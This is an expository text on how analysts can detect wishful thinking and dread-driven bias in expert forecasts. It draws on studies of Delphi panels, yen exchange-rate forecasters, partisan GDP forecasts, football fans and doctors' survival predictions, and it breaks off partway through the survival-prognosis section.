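Researchers have often chosen welcome events that are common and unwelcome events that are rare. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) examined a method that the psychologist Weinstein made popular, in which people say whether an event is more or less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Weinstein's welcome events included owning a home and living past 80, both common, while his unwelcome ones were rarer. Harris and colleagues quote an earlier study by Hoorens, Smits and Shepperd, who concluded that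 researchers in this field had mostly chosen events this way.

Harris and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how rare events can make unbiased people look optimistic. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Imagine that everyone knows for certain whether they will, and rates their own risk from −3 (much lower than average) to +3 (much higher). The 6% who will get it answer +3, and the other 94% answer −1, or slightly below average. The average answer is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76. Researchers would normally read this as optimism, but nobody has made a mistake. The average is negative because the scale stops at +3, which is too low for the few who will get cancer to offset the many who won't.

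The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about a rare welcome event, since most of them correctly expect to miss out. Researchers can therefore tell the explanations apart, because truly optimistic people should overrate their chances of rare good things as well as common ones. Harris and colleagues report that earlier studies found apparent pessimism about rare welcome events and apparent optimism about common ones, as the statistical explanation predicts. In five studies of their own, they controlled for these effects and found no remaining optimism. Their participants judged risks to themselves, so the result doesn't show that experts forecast public events without bias. But an analyst testing experts should still include some unlikely welcome outcomes and some likely dreaded ones.

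Experts can also expect outcomes they don't want. In *Drugs foresight 2020*, a panel of drug experts thought new synthetic drugs were likely to become much more common, which they considered undesirable. They thought it would be very desirable for new laws to greatly reduce designer drugs, but unlikely. These experts may have had good reason to expect bad news. Some of them may still have been wishful and given the bad news less probability than it deserved.

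The evidence about professional forecasters needs the same caution. Olsen (1997), in *Desirability Bias Among Professional Investment Managers*, concluded that managers in the United States and Taiwan overpredict outcomes they want and underpredict outcomes they do not want. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies, in which experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but it could also appear because the desirable developments had better prospects. Comparing experts who disagreed about how desirable the same development was would provide stronger evidence.

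Ecken and colleagues also propose a way to adjust the probabilities afterwards, using each expert's desirability ratings. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, a methods guide with examples from a study of European football after COVID-19, applies their procedure. The procedure requires a dataset with one row for each expert's answer to each statement. The guide recommends avoiding this work by calculating simple correlations or by removing from the probabilities whatever desirability can predict. An analyst who is testing for wishful thinking should do the extra work, because separate rows let her subtract each statement's own reference probability. Removing everything that desirability predicts would also remove real differences in likelihood whenever the welcome developments are actually more likely.

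A lack of correlation between desirability and forecast dates doesn't rule out wishful thinking either. Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, studied a large Delphi survey that helped the European Union plan its research funding. Participants estimated when various developments would happen and voted for arguments about them. Developments that attracted more votes for being desirable did not get earlier dates, and Cuhls and colleagues call this absence of a consistent bias surprising but encouraging. It would count against wishful thinking if the desirable developments were as hard to achieve as the others. But if the evidence pointed to 2040 for the desirable ones and 2035 for the rest, and wishful thinking led participants to date the desirable ones five years too early, both groups would get the same date.

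### When dread raises the forecast

Some experts assign dreaded outcomes a higher probability than the evidence supports, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. In two of their five studies, Harris and colleagues found that people overestimated the probability of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, looked for this pattern among 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. They gave each participant the numerical probability of a weather impact and asked for a warning. Participants responded by choosing a cell on a grid with rows for likelihood, from very low to high, and columns for severity. Although they could express severity through the column alone, they tended to choose a higher likelihood row for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same numerical probability.

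In the main study, Liefgreen and colleagues found the effect in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. In their pilot study, they had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. When they used participants' own severity ratings, participants in all four countries gave higher likelihoods to impacts they rated as more severe. Forecasters with more experience of such warnings were no less prone to the effect.

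Liefgreen and colleagues explain the effect by the difference in harm between understating a risk and overstating it. A forecaster who understates the risk of a deadly flood may leave people unprepared, while one who overstates it causes some needless trouble. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and that each percentage point of understatement does three times as much harm as a point of overstatement. She minimises the expected harm by stating 25%, because she thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the right probability is no higher than that. If both mistakes were equally harmful, she would state 20%, even though her beliefs about the flood would be the same. The weather forecasters had the probability in front of them, so they too may have raised their warnings without believing that the severe impacts were more likely.

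An analyst can test this explanation. *Too Worried to Judge*, an article on medical decisions, describes earlier work by Harris and colleagues in which people gave higher estimates when the consequences were more severe. On their account, people inflate an estimate as a precaution only when they can act on it. So an analyst can ask the expert for one forecast that will decide whether to issue a warning and another that won't affect any decision. If she gives dreaded outcomes high probabilities only in the first, she is guarding against a serious mistake. If she also does so in the second, she probably believes them.

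An expert of this sort has a negative tilt in the main test. Suppose one such expert, C, gives the four regulatory decisions 40%, 20%, 27% and 35%. She matches the reference on both welcome outcomes and exceeds it by an average of 0.75 on the dreaded ones, so her overall level is 0.38 and her tilt is −0.38. An expert who forecasts everything 0.38 too high, then lowers what she hopes for and raises what she dreads by the same amount, would produce the same numbers. C's forecasts of outcomes she is indifferent to can distinguish the two explanations. If those forecasts roughly match the reference, only her dread is raising her forecasts. If they exceed it by about 0.38, she has a high overall level.

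Forecasts of neutral outcomes may also change the conclusion about A. Harris and colleagues cite Vosgerau, who found that people overestimated both good and bad outcomes relative to neutral ones, although other researchers failed to replicate the result for good outcomes. If A's forecasts of neutral outcomes match the reference, she overestimates only the outcomes that matter to her, rather than all outcomes, as the four decisions suggested.

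Wishful thinking and caution can also cancel out. If a public health official's inclination to believe that an epidemic won't come lowers her forecast by 0.5, and her fear of giving too little warning raises it by 0.5, her deviation is zero. The test measures the net effect of everything that differs between welcome and dreaded outcomes, so a tilt of zero does not prove that wishes have no influence.

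### A wish that all the experts share

The test has a more serious limit when the reference probability is a panel average and everyone on the panel wants the same thing. For a given outcome, let E again be the log-odds that the evidence supports, L an expert's overall level, s her slope and r the desirability rating that all the experts share. Leaving noise aside:

expert's log-odds = E + L + s × r

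panel's average log-odds = E + (average L) + (average s) × r

deviation = (L − average L) + (s − average s) × r

The subtraction removes E, as intended, but it also removes the panel's average wishful thinking, so the analyst estimates only how much more wishful this expert is than her colleagues. If every expert has a slope of 0.3, the analyst will estimate a slope of zero for each. An expert with a slope of 0.5 on a panel that averages 0.3 will seem to have a slope of 0.2.

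Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 40%, 20%, 15% and 20% for the four regulatory decisions, but every panel member gives the same forecasts as B. The panel averages are then 60%, 35%, 7% and 10%, so B's deviations are all zero and she passes the test. An unbiased newcomer who forecasts 40%, 20%, 15% and 20% gets a tilt of −0.81 and looks like a pessimist, despite being the only accurate forecaster.

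Adding experts to the panel doesn't reduce the bias from a shared wish, because the wish moves all their forecasts in the same direction instead of averaging out as random errors do. The analyst can't learn anything from the average slope across the panel either, because the experts' deviations from their own average must cancel. If some experts have positive slopes, others must have negative ones, however wishful the whole group is. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions based on a Delphi study may suffer when the experts share a strong wish.

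Letting the experts discuss their forecasts may hide the problem further. Ecken and colleagues found that desirability bias shrank over successive rounds of a Delphi study, though it did not always disappear. Some experts may have corrected their wishful forecasts after reading others' views, but experts who see the group's average also tend to move toward it. If each expert moves halfway to that average in log-odds, the differences between their slopes are halved, but the panel's average slope stays the same. An analyst who measures bias by comparing the experts with one another would see an improvement even though the group as a whole is as wishful as before.

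The analyst therefore needs a reference that the shared wish has not affected. Hopes can't change a base rate once the past cases are chosen, but they may influence which cases an expert considers comparable. Traders who share a hope can push up a market price, but people without that hope can profit by betting against them, which limits the distortion if enough of them do so. A panel average can also serve if its members want different things. If half rate an outcome +2, half rate it −2, and all have equal slopes, the wishes cancel in the average and the analyst can measure each expert's full slope.

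## Comparing experts who want opposite outcomes

When experts on a panel want different things, an analyst can compare the two sides with each other instead of with an outside estimate. Suppose that an economist at a Japanese car exporter and one at an oil importer both forecast whether the yen will fall against the dollar this year. A weaker yen makes Japanese cars more competitive abroad and imported oil dearer at home, so the exporter hopes for a fall and the importer dreads one. Let E again be the log-odds that the evidence supports, L₁ and L₂ the two economists' overall levels, r₁ and r₂ their desirability ratings, and s a desirability slope that they share. Leaving noise aside:

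exporter's log-odds = E + L₁ + s × r₁

importer's log-odds = E + L₂ + s × r₂

difference = (L₁ − L₂) + s × (r₁ − r₂)

E cancels because both experts are forecasting the same event, so the analyst doesn't need a reference probability or the eventual outcome. If the exporter puts the probability of a fall in the yen at 60% and the importer puts it at 40%, their forecasts differ by 0.81 in log-odds. If they rate the desirability of a fall at +2 and −2, respectively, the slope is 0.81/4, or about 0.20.

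That calculation assumes the two economists have the same evidence and the same overall level. Asking many economists on each side averages out personal habits, but not differences between the two sides. If exporters' economists all hear from American customers and importers' economists don't, the two groups may disagree for reasons unrelated to their wishes.

### Exporters, importers and the yen

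Ito (1988) made this comparison with real forecasts in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*. Twice a month from May 1985 to June 1987, the Japan Center for International Finance telephoned foreign exchange experts at 44 institutions and asked them to forecast the yen/dollar rate one, three and six months ahead. The institutions were 15 banks and brokers, 4 securities companies, 6 trading companies, 9 exporters, 5 life insurers and 5 importers. Ito had 51 rounds of forecasts with no missing answers.

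He assumed that each forecast had three parts:

forecast = part common to everyone on that date + the institution's own constant lean + random error

Subtracting the average of all 44 forecasts from an institution's forecast removes the common part. Averaging the remainder over the 51 rounds gives an estimate of the institution's lean relative to the others. Ito didn't need to know how the forecasters arrived at the common part, as long as they all shared it. Because the respondents were kept anonymous, he could not sort them into industries himself, so he treated each of the centre's industry averages as one forecaster's forecast.

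The table gives the leans in percent. A positive number means the group expected a weaker yen than the average respondent did, and an asterisk marks estimates more than twice their standard error.

| Group | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters | +0.65* | +1.29* | +1.83* |
| Importers | −0.52* | −0.08 | −0.43 |
| Trading companies | −0.54* | −1.02* | −0.91* |
| Banks and brokers | +0.02 | −0.23 | −0.94* |
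| Securities companies | +0.31 | +0.56 | +0.74 |
| Life insurers | −0.33 | −0.82 | +0.30 |
| Exporters minus importers | +1.16* | +1.40* | +2.27* |

Exporters and importers differ in the direction that wishful thinking predicts at every horizon, and the gap is large compared with the movements they were forecasting. On average, the respondents expected the yen to rise by 1.4% over the next month, but exporters expected 0.8% and importers 1.9%. The last row is more informative than the first two because the average of all 44 respondents depends on how many exporters and importers the centre happened to include.

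The gap persisted even though the centre sent its members the overall and industry averages the day after each survey, so exporters could see every fortnight that they expected a weaker yen than everyone else. Ito also checked whether the groups reacted differently to recent movements in the exchange rate, as they might if they used different forecasting models. He found little sign of this, and the exporters' forecasts differed from the rest mainly by a constant amount.

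Other parts of the table fit wishful thinking less well, so groups of forecasters evidently differ for other reasons too. Trading companies both import and export, so it isn't obvious which way they wanted the yen to move. Ito notes that the nine largest earned somewhat more from importing (23.6% of revenue in 1983) than from exporting (about 20%). But if this small imbalance explains why they expected a stronger yen, importers should have leaned further the same way, and at three months they hardly did. Banks had no obvious reason to want a strong yen either, yet their six-month lean was about half the size of the exporters'.

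Ito suggests one such reason. Japanese manufacturers and trading companies usually set an internal exchange rate for their own accounts, and they may set it slightly wrong on purpose to encourage the sales department. Their experts may have given forecasts close to that rate. He also considers whether companies gave strategic forecasts to move the market, but doubts that one respondent in 44 could move it much.

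The 1988 abstract mentions only that the institutions differed, while the abstract of the journal version, Ito's *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations* (1990), lists "wishful expectations" as one of four major findings. The term describes the pattern well, but the data can't show that wishes caused it. Exporters wanted a weak yen throughout the two years, so any other lasting difference between exporters and importers could have produced the same gap.

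### When the wishes change sides

A change in the president's party reverses what many American economists want. If supporters of each party hope that the economy will do well under their own president, wishful thinking should raise Democrats' growth forecasts under a Democrat and Republicans' forecasts under a Republican. An analyst can then calculate a double difference, which is the gap between the two groups' forecasts under one party's president minus the gap under the other's. This cancels out any constant difference between the groups.

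*Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) applied this method to the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. Most such surveys are anonymous, but the Journal prints its forecasters' names, so the researchers could look for their political donations, party registrations and political jobs, such as an appointment in a president's administration.

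July 2023 slides by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, also titled *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, describe an earlier round of the work, which covered January 1986 to April 2023. The researchers counted donations as evidence of party affiliation only if more than 80% of them went to one party. They found political records for 126 of 233 forecasters. After dropping independents, people with conflicting records and some others, they had 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans. The sample has since grown to more than 300 economists, according to Lakdawala.

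These are the average forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) two quarters ahead:

| | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic president | 2.60% | 2.64% | −0.04 |
| Republican president | 2.68% | 3.11% | −0.44 |

The second gap is −0.44 rather than −0.43 because the researchers rounded the forecasts after subtracting. The double difference is −0.04 − (−0.44) = 0.40 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.11. A stricter calculation that adjusts for each forecaster's usual level and each month's conditions gives 0.45. According to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025), the gap under Republican presidents is roughly 10–15% of average growth.

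To turn the double difference into a slope, suppose that every forecaster rates faster growth +1 under a president of her own party and −1 under the other party's, and that the slope s is the same for everyone. It is now in percentage points of growth instead of log-odds. If D and R are the two groups' overall levels:

gap under a Democratic president = (D − R) + 2s

gap under a Republican president = (D − R) − 2s

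double difference = 4s

A double difference of 0.40 gives a slope of 0.10, which means each group would forecast growth 0.1 points too high under its own party's president and 0.1 points too low under the other party's. But nobody asked these economists what they wanted, so the ratings are guesses based on their party. Some Republicans surely hoped for strong growth under Barack Obama.

The result doesn't depend on any one presidency. When Kay and colleagues left out one president at a time (treating Ronald Reagan and the elder George Bush as one), the estimate stayed between 0.37 and 0.50. It was also similar whether they identified a forecaster's party using only donations or only voter registrations.

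But the White House changed party only five times in those 37 years. The standard errors allow for each forecaster's habits, but not for something else that may have moved all the Republican forecasters around the time the president changed. Kay and colleagues partly address this by also looking at Congress, using an index that runs from 0, when Republicans hold the presidency and both chambers, to 7, when Democrats do. Around midterm elections, when the president stays the same, Democrats' forecasts rose by 0.09 points relative to Republicans' for each step up the index.

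An earlier draft of *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, February 2023) follows the forecasts month by month around two elections. It found no significant gap between Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts before Donald Trump's victory in 2016. The gap opened gradually after his inauguration, and nine months after the election Democrats' forecasts had fallen by about 0.5 points relative to Republicans'. After Obama's victory in 2008, Democrats' forecasts rose by about 0.7 points relative to Republicans', although that estimate is much less certain.

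### Which group is biased

The researchers have described nearly the same number in opposite ways. In the abstract of the February 2023 draft, Democrats' growth forecasts, relative to Republicans', are 0.4 points higher when a Democrat is president than when a Republican is. In the 2025 abstract, Republicans forecast growth 0.3–0.4 points higher than Democrats when a Republican is president. Each version would lead readers to suspect the party it describes as more optimistic.

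A double difference can be described from either party's side, so "Democrats gain 0.4 on Republicans when a Democrat takes office" and "Republicans gain 0.4 on Democrats when a Republican takes office" mean the same thing. The 2023 draft's only error is in its conclusion, which omits the comparison with Republican presidencies and claims that Democrats forecast 0.4 points more than Republicans under a Democratic president, although the draft's own table shows both groups forecasting 2.64%.

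To say which group is biased, the analyst would need to know what the evidence supported. In the July 2023 slides, the forecasts under Republican presidents were 2.68% from Democrats and 3.11% from Republicans. If the evidence supported 2.68%, the Republicans were too optimistic by 0.43 points, and if it supported 3.11%, the Democrats were too pessimistic by the same amount. If it supported 2.9%, both groups were wrong by about 0.2 points, in opposite directions. The double difference is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

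The blogger himaginary (2025), in *専門家のマクロ経済予測における党派的なバイアス*, repeats the 2025 paper's conclusion, which attributes the bias to Republicans becoming more optimistic under Republican presidents. The average forecasts don't settle this, because the economy's prospects also differed between Republican and Democratic presidencies. Republicans' forecasts were 0.47 points higher under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones, while Democrats' were only 0.07 points higher. If prospects were really 0.47 points better under Republican presidents, the Republicans noticed the improvement and the Democrats mostly missed it. In the February draft, which covers 2003 to 2020, the changes are more evenly divided. Republicans' forecasts were 0.26 points higher under Republican presidents, and Democrats' were 0.15 points lower.

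The close agreement under Democratic presidents also doesn't show that both groups were unbiased then. Suppose that, apart from wishful thinking, Republican forecasters predict 0.24 points more growth than Democrats under every president, and that everyone has the slope of 0.10 calculated above. Wishful thinking would then narrow the gap to −0.24 + 0.20 = −0.04 under a Democratic president and widen it to −0.24 − 0.20 = −0.44 under a Republican. These match the observed gaps, even though both groups are equally wishful under every president.

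Kay and colleagues also compared the forecasts with actual growth, ignoring the sign of each error.

| Average error, percentage points | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic president | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Republican president | 2.80 | 3.16 |

Republicans were less accurate than Democrats under both parties' presidents, and the gap was 0.27 points larger under Republican ones. This double difference has a standard error of 0.39, so it could easily be due to chance. The stricter calculation gives a more precise estimate of 0.17 points, with a standard error of 0.07. The 2025 paper concludes that partisan optimism makes Republicans' forecasts worse.

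Another possible explanation is that growth under Republican presidents was often disappointing for reasons nobody could foresee, in which case anyone who had forecast more growth would have been less accurate. In *Presidents and the US Economy*, Blinder and Watson (2016) found that the US economy grew considerably faster under Democratic presidents, mainly because of milder oil shocks, better productivity and more favourable conditions abroad. They did not find that more expansionary policy explained the difference.

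Suppose the evidence supports a growth forecast of 3.1% under a Republican president. Republicans forecast 3.1%, while Democrats forecast 2.7% because they dislike the president. An unexpected oil shock then reduces growth to 2.0%, so the unbiased Republican forecast is off by 1.1 points and the biased Democratic one by only 0.7. Such shocks would average out over many presidencies, but the survey covers seven presidents, and both the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic struck under Republicans. The accuracy results therefore make Republican optimism somewhat more likely, but they can't rule out Democratic pessimism.

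### Tax cuts or party loyalty

Kay and colleagues think the gap comes from a disagreement about economics. In their view, Republican forecasters sincerely expect more growth from tax cuts than Democratic forecasters do, and Republican presidents are more likely to cut taxes. As evidence, they report in their 2025 paper that Republican forecasters become more optimistic when tax cuts are prominent in public discussion. This disagreement would also explain why the gap is small under Democratic presidents.

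This would break the assumption behind the double difference. The method removes constant differences between the groups, but a disagreement about tax cuts matters more when a tax cut is likely. Its effect therefore changes with the president, just as the wishes do.

The researchers found no clear partisan gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. They explain this with a model in which a forecaster combines recent data with her prior beliefs and relies more on the beliefs when the data are noisy. GDP is harder to forecast than the other variables, so prior beliefs get more weight in GDP forecasts. If two forecasters' prior beliefs about growth differ by 0.8 points and each gives those beliefs half the weight, their forecasts will differ by 0.4 points. If their beliefs about unemployment also differ by 0.8 points but get only 5% of the weight, the forecasts will differ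 by 0.04 points.

A wish would behave in much the same way, because it too has more influence when the evidence is weak. So the absence of a gap in the other forecasts doesn't favour beliefs about taxes over party loyalty. Those forecasts may also have gaps that the estimates are too imprecise to detect. For unemployment, the double difference is −0.01 points with a standard error of 0.05, so an effect of about −0.1 can't be ruled out. By the usual rule of thumb, growth that is 0.4 points faster for half a year lowers unemployment by only about that much. For inflation, the estimate is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.12. A negative estimate is consistent with wishful thinking, since people presumably want low inflation under their own president, but this one is too imprecise to mean much.

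The timing of the optimism is better evidence, but it is ambiguous in the same way. Tax cuts are likely to be in the news when a Republican president has a good chance of passing them, and Republicans then have more reason to be hopeful about his presidency in general.

Cases where the president's tax policy is unusual for his party would be more informative. The table shows which group should forecast faster growth under each explanation, apart from any constant difference between the groups. It assumes that Republicans also expect more harm from tax rises than Democrats do.

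| | If the groups disagree about taxes | If each group wants its own president to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Republican president cuts taxes | Republicans | Republicans |
| Republican president raises taxes | Democrats | Republicans |
| Democratic president cuts taxes | Republicans | Democrats |
| Democratic president raises taxes | Democrats | Democrats |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish the explanations. The survey period includes an example of each, since the elder Bush agreed to raise taxes in 1990 and Obama extended most of his predecessor's tax cuts in 2010. Two episodes would not settle the matter, but researchers could also ask forecasters how much growth they expect under the current president with and without a particular tax cut. If the groups disagree only about the tax cut's effect, their forecasts without it should agree.

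Even then, a forecaster might believe that tax cuts work because she wants them. An economist at an investment bank would probably pay less tax after a cut, and she may like to think the cut is good for the country. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), a study of households, finds that people who expect a policy to benefit them personally also expect the whole economy to do better. It attributes this to people extrapolating from their own prospects to everyone's, which they can do without wishful thinking. Professional forecasters may do the same, or they may just have learned different economics. Kay and colleagues' explanation fits their evidence a little better than simple party loyalty does, but it doesn't explain why Republicans and Democrats believe different things about taxes.

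### How the mix of experts changes the average

Someone using a panel's forecast may care less about which experts are biased than about whether the biases cancel out. That depends on how many experts want each outcome and how much their wishes shift their forecasts.

Suppose that the evidence supports 30%, or −0.85 in log-odds, and that a panel has 80 experts who welcome the outcome and 20 who dread it. Wishes move each forecast by 0.3, up for the first group and down for the second. The 80 therefore say about 37% and the 20 say about 24%. The average shift is

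0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.18

so the panel's average log-odds are −0.67, or about 34%. If all 100 experts welcomed the outcome, the average would be 37%. With 50 on each side, the shifts would cancel and the average would be 30%.

A simple average of the probabilities gives nearly the same answers, 34% for the lopsided panel and 30.4% for the balanced one. The median can be much worse. If the experts differ only in their wishes, the median of the lopsided panel is 37%, the same as if the 20 dissenters weren't there. It would still be 37% with 51 experts on one side and 49 on the other. Experts on real panels also disagree for many other reasons, which brings the median closer to the mean.

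An analyst who knows which outcome each expert wants can correct for a lopsided panel by averaging each side separately and then taking the midpoint. Here, the midpoint of 37% and 24% in log-odds is 30%. This gives the 20 experts on the smaller side as much influence as the other 80, so chance differences among those 20 matter more. If forecasts vary equally within each side, the midpoint's standard error is a quarter larger than that of a simple average of all 100. That is usually worth accepting in a panel of 100, but not if the smaller side has only two or three people.

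The midpoint is right only if wishes move both sides equally. If the experts who welcome the outcome raise their forecasts by 0.3 and those who dread it don't lower theirs at all, the midpoint is still 0.15 too high, and the panel's forecast is 33%. This may be true of the Journal's economists, who include almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. If the 2025 paper is right that only the Republicans are biased, the average growth forecast under a Republican president is still about 0.2 points too high.

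## Checking forecasts against what happened

Comparing experts with one another shows how far apart they are, but not which of them is closer to the truth. To find that out, an analyst can compare their forecasts with what happened. She needs many resolved forecasts (ones whose outcome is known), because a single outcome reveals little about a probability. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect all the expert's forecasts on a fixed list of questions, along with the desirability ratings she gave beforehand.
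2. Sort the forecasts into those about welcome events, dreaded events and events that leave her indifferent.
3. In each group, subtract the share of events that happened from the average forecast. The result is the group's average signed error.
4. Subtract the average for dreaded events from the average for welcome ones.

Suppose an energy expert has made 200 forecasts whose outcomes are now known, 100 about events she welcomed and 100 about events she dreaded. Her forecasts of the welcome events averaged 55%, but 45 happened, so she was 10 percentage points too high. Her forecasts of the dreaded events averaged 38%, and 40 happened, so she was 2 points too low. The 12-point difference between these errors is in the direction wishful thinking would produce, and taking the difference largely cancels any general tendency she has to forecast too high or too low.

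The welcome and dreaded events should be about equally likely, as in the test with reference probabilities. Suppose 20% of the welcome events and 80% of the dreaded ones happen, and a cautious expert moves every forecast halfway to 50%. She forecasts 35% and 65%, so her average signed errors are +15 and −15 points. The analyst would find a 30-point difference even though the expert's wishes had no effect.

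### Brier scores and calibration curves

Forecasters are often judged by their Brier score, which is the average of their squared errors. A score of 0 is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. But squaring removes the sign of each error, so the score can't distinguish wishful thinking from pessimism. If half of the welcome events and half of the dreaded ones happen, an expert who gives 70% to every welcome event and 30% to every dreaded one scores 0.29, and so does a pessimist who does the opposite.

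The score also depends heavily on how predictable the events are:

Brier score = (average signed error)² + variance of the errors

The variance is usually by far the larger part. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports doctors' estimates of the chance that patients with incurable cancer would survive for various periods. The doctors' Brier score was 0.016 for one day and 0.169 for 30 days, yet their average forecast was about two percentage points too low in both cases. The 30-day score is about ten times worse because it is much harder to know who will be alive in a month than tomorrow.

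A calibration curve shows whether forecasts were too high or too low. To draw one, the analyst groups forecasts into bands, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and plots each band's average forecast on the horizontal axis against the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, the points fall on the diagonal. The analyst should draw separate curves for welcome and dreaded events, because errors in opposite directions may cancel out in a single curve.

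| Influence on the forecasts | Curve for welcome events | Curve for dreaded events |
|---|---|---|
| Wishful thinking | Below the diagonal | Above the diagonal |
| High overall level | Below the diagonal | Below the diagonal |
| Overconfidence | Above it for low forecasts, below it for high ones | Same as for welcome events |

The curves also show when the two groups are hard to compare. The cautious expert would give every welcome event 35% and every dreaded one 65%, so her two curves would not overlap. Each band needs plenty of forecasts, so three or four wide bands are usually better than ten narrow ones. Even if an expert is right to give each of 20 independent events a 70% chance, anywhere from 50% to 90% of them could easily happen.

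### Football fans over a season

In *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Massey, Simmons and Armor recruited similar numbers of fans of each of the 32 teams in the National Football League, the main professional league in American football. Before each of the 17 weeks of the 2008 season, the fans picked the winner of every game and predicted the margin. The analysis covers the 386 people who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys.

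Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins. The most accurate fan each week also won a $50 gift card. The researchers posted everyone's earnings online, and the fans could see who had won each game.

Fans picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time, but those teams won only 50% of their games. Bad luck can't explain the 19-point gap, because the sample included supporters of every team, and when one team unexpectedly loses, another unexpectedly wins. A preference for strong-looking teams doesn't explain it either. After Massey and colleagues adjusted for the bookmakers' expected margin, the actual result, the quality of the teams and each fan's familiarity with them, fans were still 16 points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite.

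The bias was also larger when fans felt more strongly about a team. Before the season, they rated how much they liked the teams. For each standard deviation (a typical difference between ratings) higher they rated a team, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to pick it. Half the fans also rated each week how much they wanted their favourite to win, and each standard deviation on that scale added about 5 points. This result is less secure because they gave the rating after making their picks, and predicting a win may have made them want it more.

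The bias was largest when the teams were evenly matched, as we would expect if wishing adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. When bookmakers' margins implied that a team had a 50% chance of winning, about 70% of its fans picked it. The fans never gave probabilities, so we can't tell from this how much wishing changed the probabilities they had in mind, although Massey and colleagues describe it as a 50% event seeming 70% likely. If all the fans had thought their team had a 51% chance, all of them would have picked it. But the fans' predicted margins also favoured their own teams, so they weren't just using their loyalties to break ties.

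Four months of feedback did not make the fans less biased, but they did get better at telling which games their team would win. Massey and colleagues explain how both can be true with two imaginary weather forecasters in New Haven, where the temperature averages 50 °F. One predicts 50 °F every day, so she has no bias but can't tell a warm day from a cold one. The other can tell them apart, but his predictions average 60 °F. The fans became more like the second forecaster, but only in picking winners, not in predicting margins.

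These results don't show how biased experts are, because most experts probably care less about most of the events they forecast than a fan cares about a team, and have more to lose by being wrong than the fans, who earned about $10 on average over the season. But the fans had advantages that experts often lack, since they answered the same kind of question every week and learned the results within days. If that practice didn't remove the fans' bias, a specialist who waits ten years for a result can't assume that experience has made her forecasts unbiased.

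Other research makes it harder to dismiss the result as fans cheering for their team. In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey promised fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game, and the optimism persisted with the larger reward. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* describes a study by Love, Kopeć and Guest in which reporters at the sports broadcaster ESPN were over-optimistic too. The reporters are closer to experts than fans are, although they may also have favourite teams. In the same study, fans' forecasts for their own teams added up to more than 300 wins, which exceeds the number of games in a season. When forecasts are about competing outcomes, an analyst can add them up in this way to detect a shared bias before any of the outcomes are known.

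### Doctors' forecasts of survival

Doctors presumably want their patients to live, so their survival forecasts are a good place to look for wishful thinking among experts. For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000), Christakis and Lamont telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to one of five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. They analysed forecasts by 343 doctors for 468 patients. The doctors gave their answers to the researchers, not the patients, so they had no need to be comforting.

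Christakis and Lamont counted a forecast as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as the doctor predicted. By this standard, 20% of forecasts were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. Patients who died very soon weigh heavily in this average, since one who lives 3 days instead of a predicted 90 contributes a ratio of 30. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) gives the medians, which are less extreme, as 77 days predicted and 24 days survived.

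Even unbiased forecasts can look optimistic by this standard. Suppose a patient's chance of dying is the same every day, and the doctor correctly predicts the average survival of such patients. Many will die sooner than average, and a few will live much longer. About 49% of her forecasts would then count as optimistic, 26% as pessimistic and only 25% as accurate. The Chicago doctors' low accuracy is therefore not surprising, but their errors were more lopsided than those in this example.

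Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who had known a patient longer made less accurate forecasts, and suggest that a doctor with less contact may forecast better because she has less personal investment in the outcome. Their results don't support the idea that attachment to patients makes doctors optimistic, because the error they report as increasing was pessimism. With each extra year that a doctor had known a patient, the odds of an overly pessimistic forecast, as opposed to an accurate one, rose by 12%. Gwilliam, Keeley and colleagues, in *Prognosticating in patients with advanced cancer*, found no link between accuracy and how long the doctor had known the patient, but about three-quarters of their doctors had known the patient for less than a week.

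The later study by Stone and colleagues casts more doubt on the idea that doctors are generally too hopeful. They collected forecasts from an estimated 431 doctors and 777 nurses for 1,833 patients in England and Wales. They asked how long each patient would live and also how likely the patient was to survive to certain dates.

| Period | Doctors' average forecast | Nurses' average forecast | Patients who survived |
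|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| 7 days | 83.2% | 84.5% | 86.3% |
| 30 days | 58.2% | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| 60 days | 43.1% | 45.0% | 43.2% |

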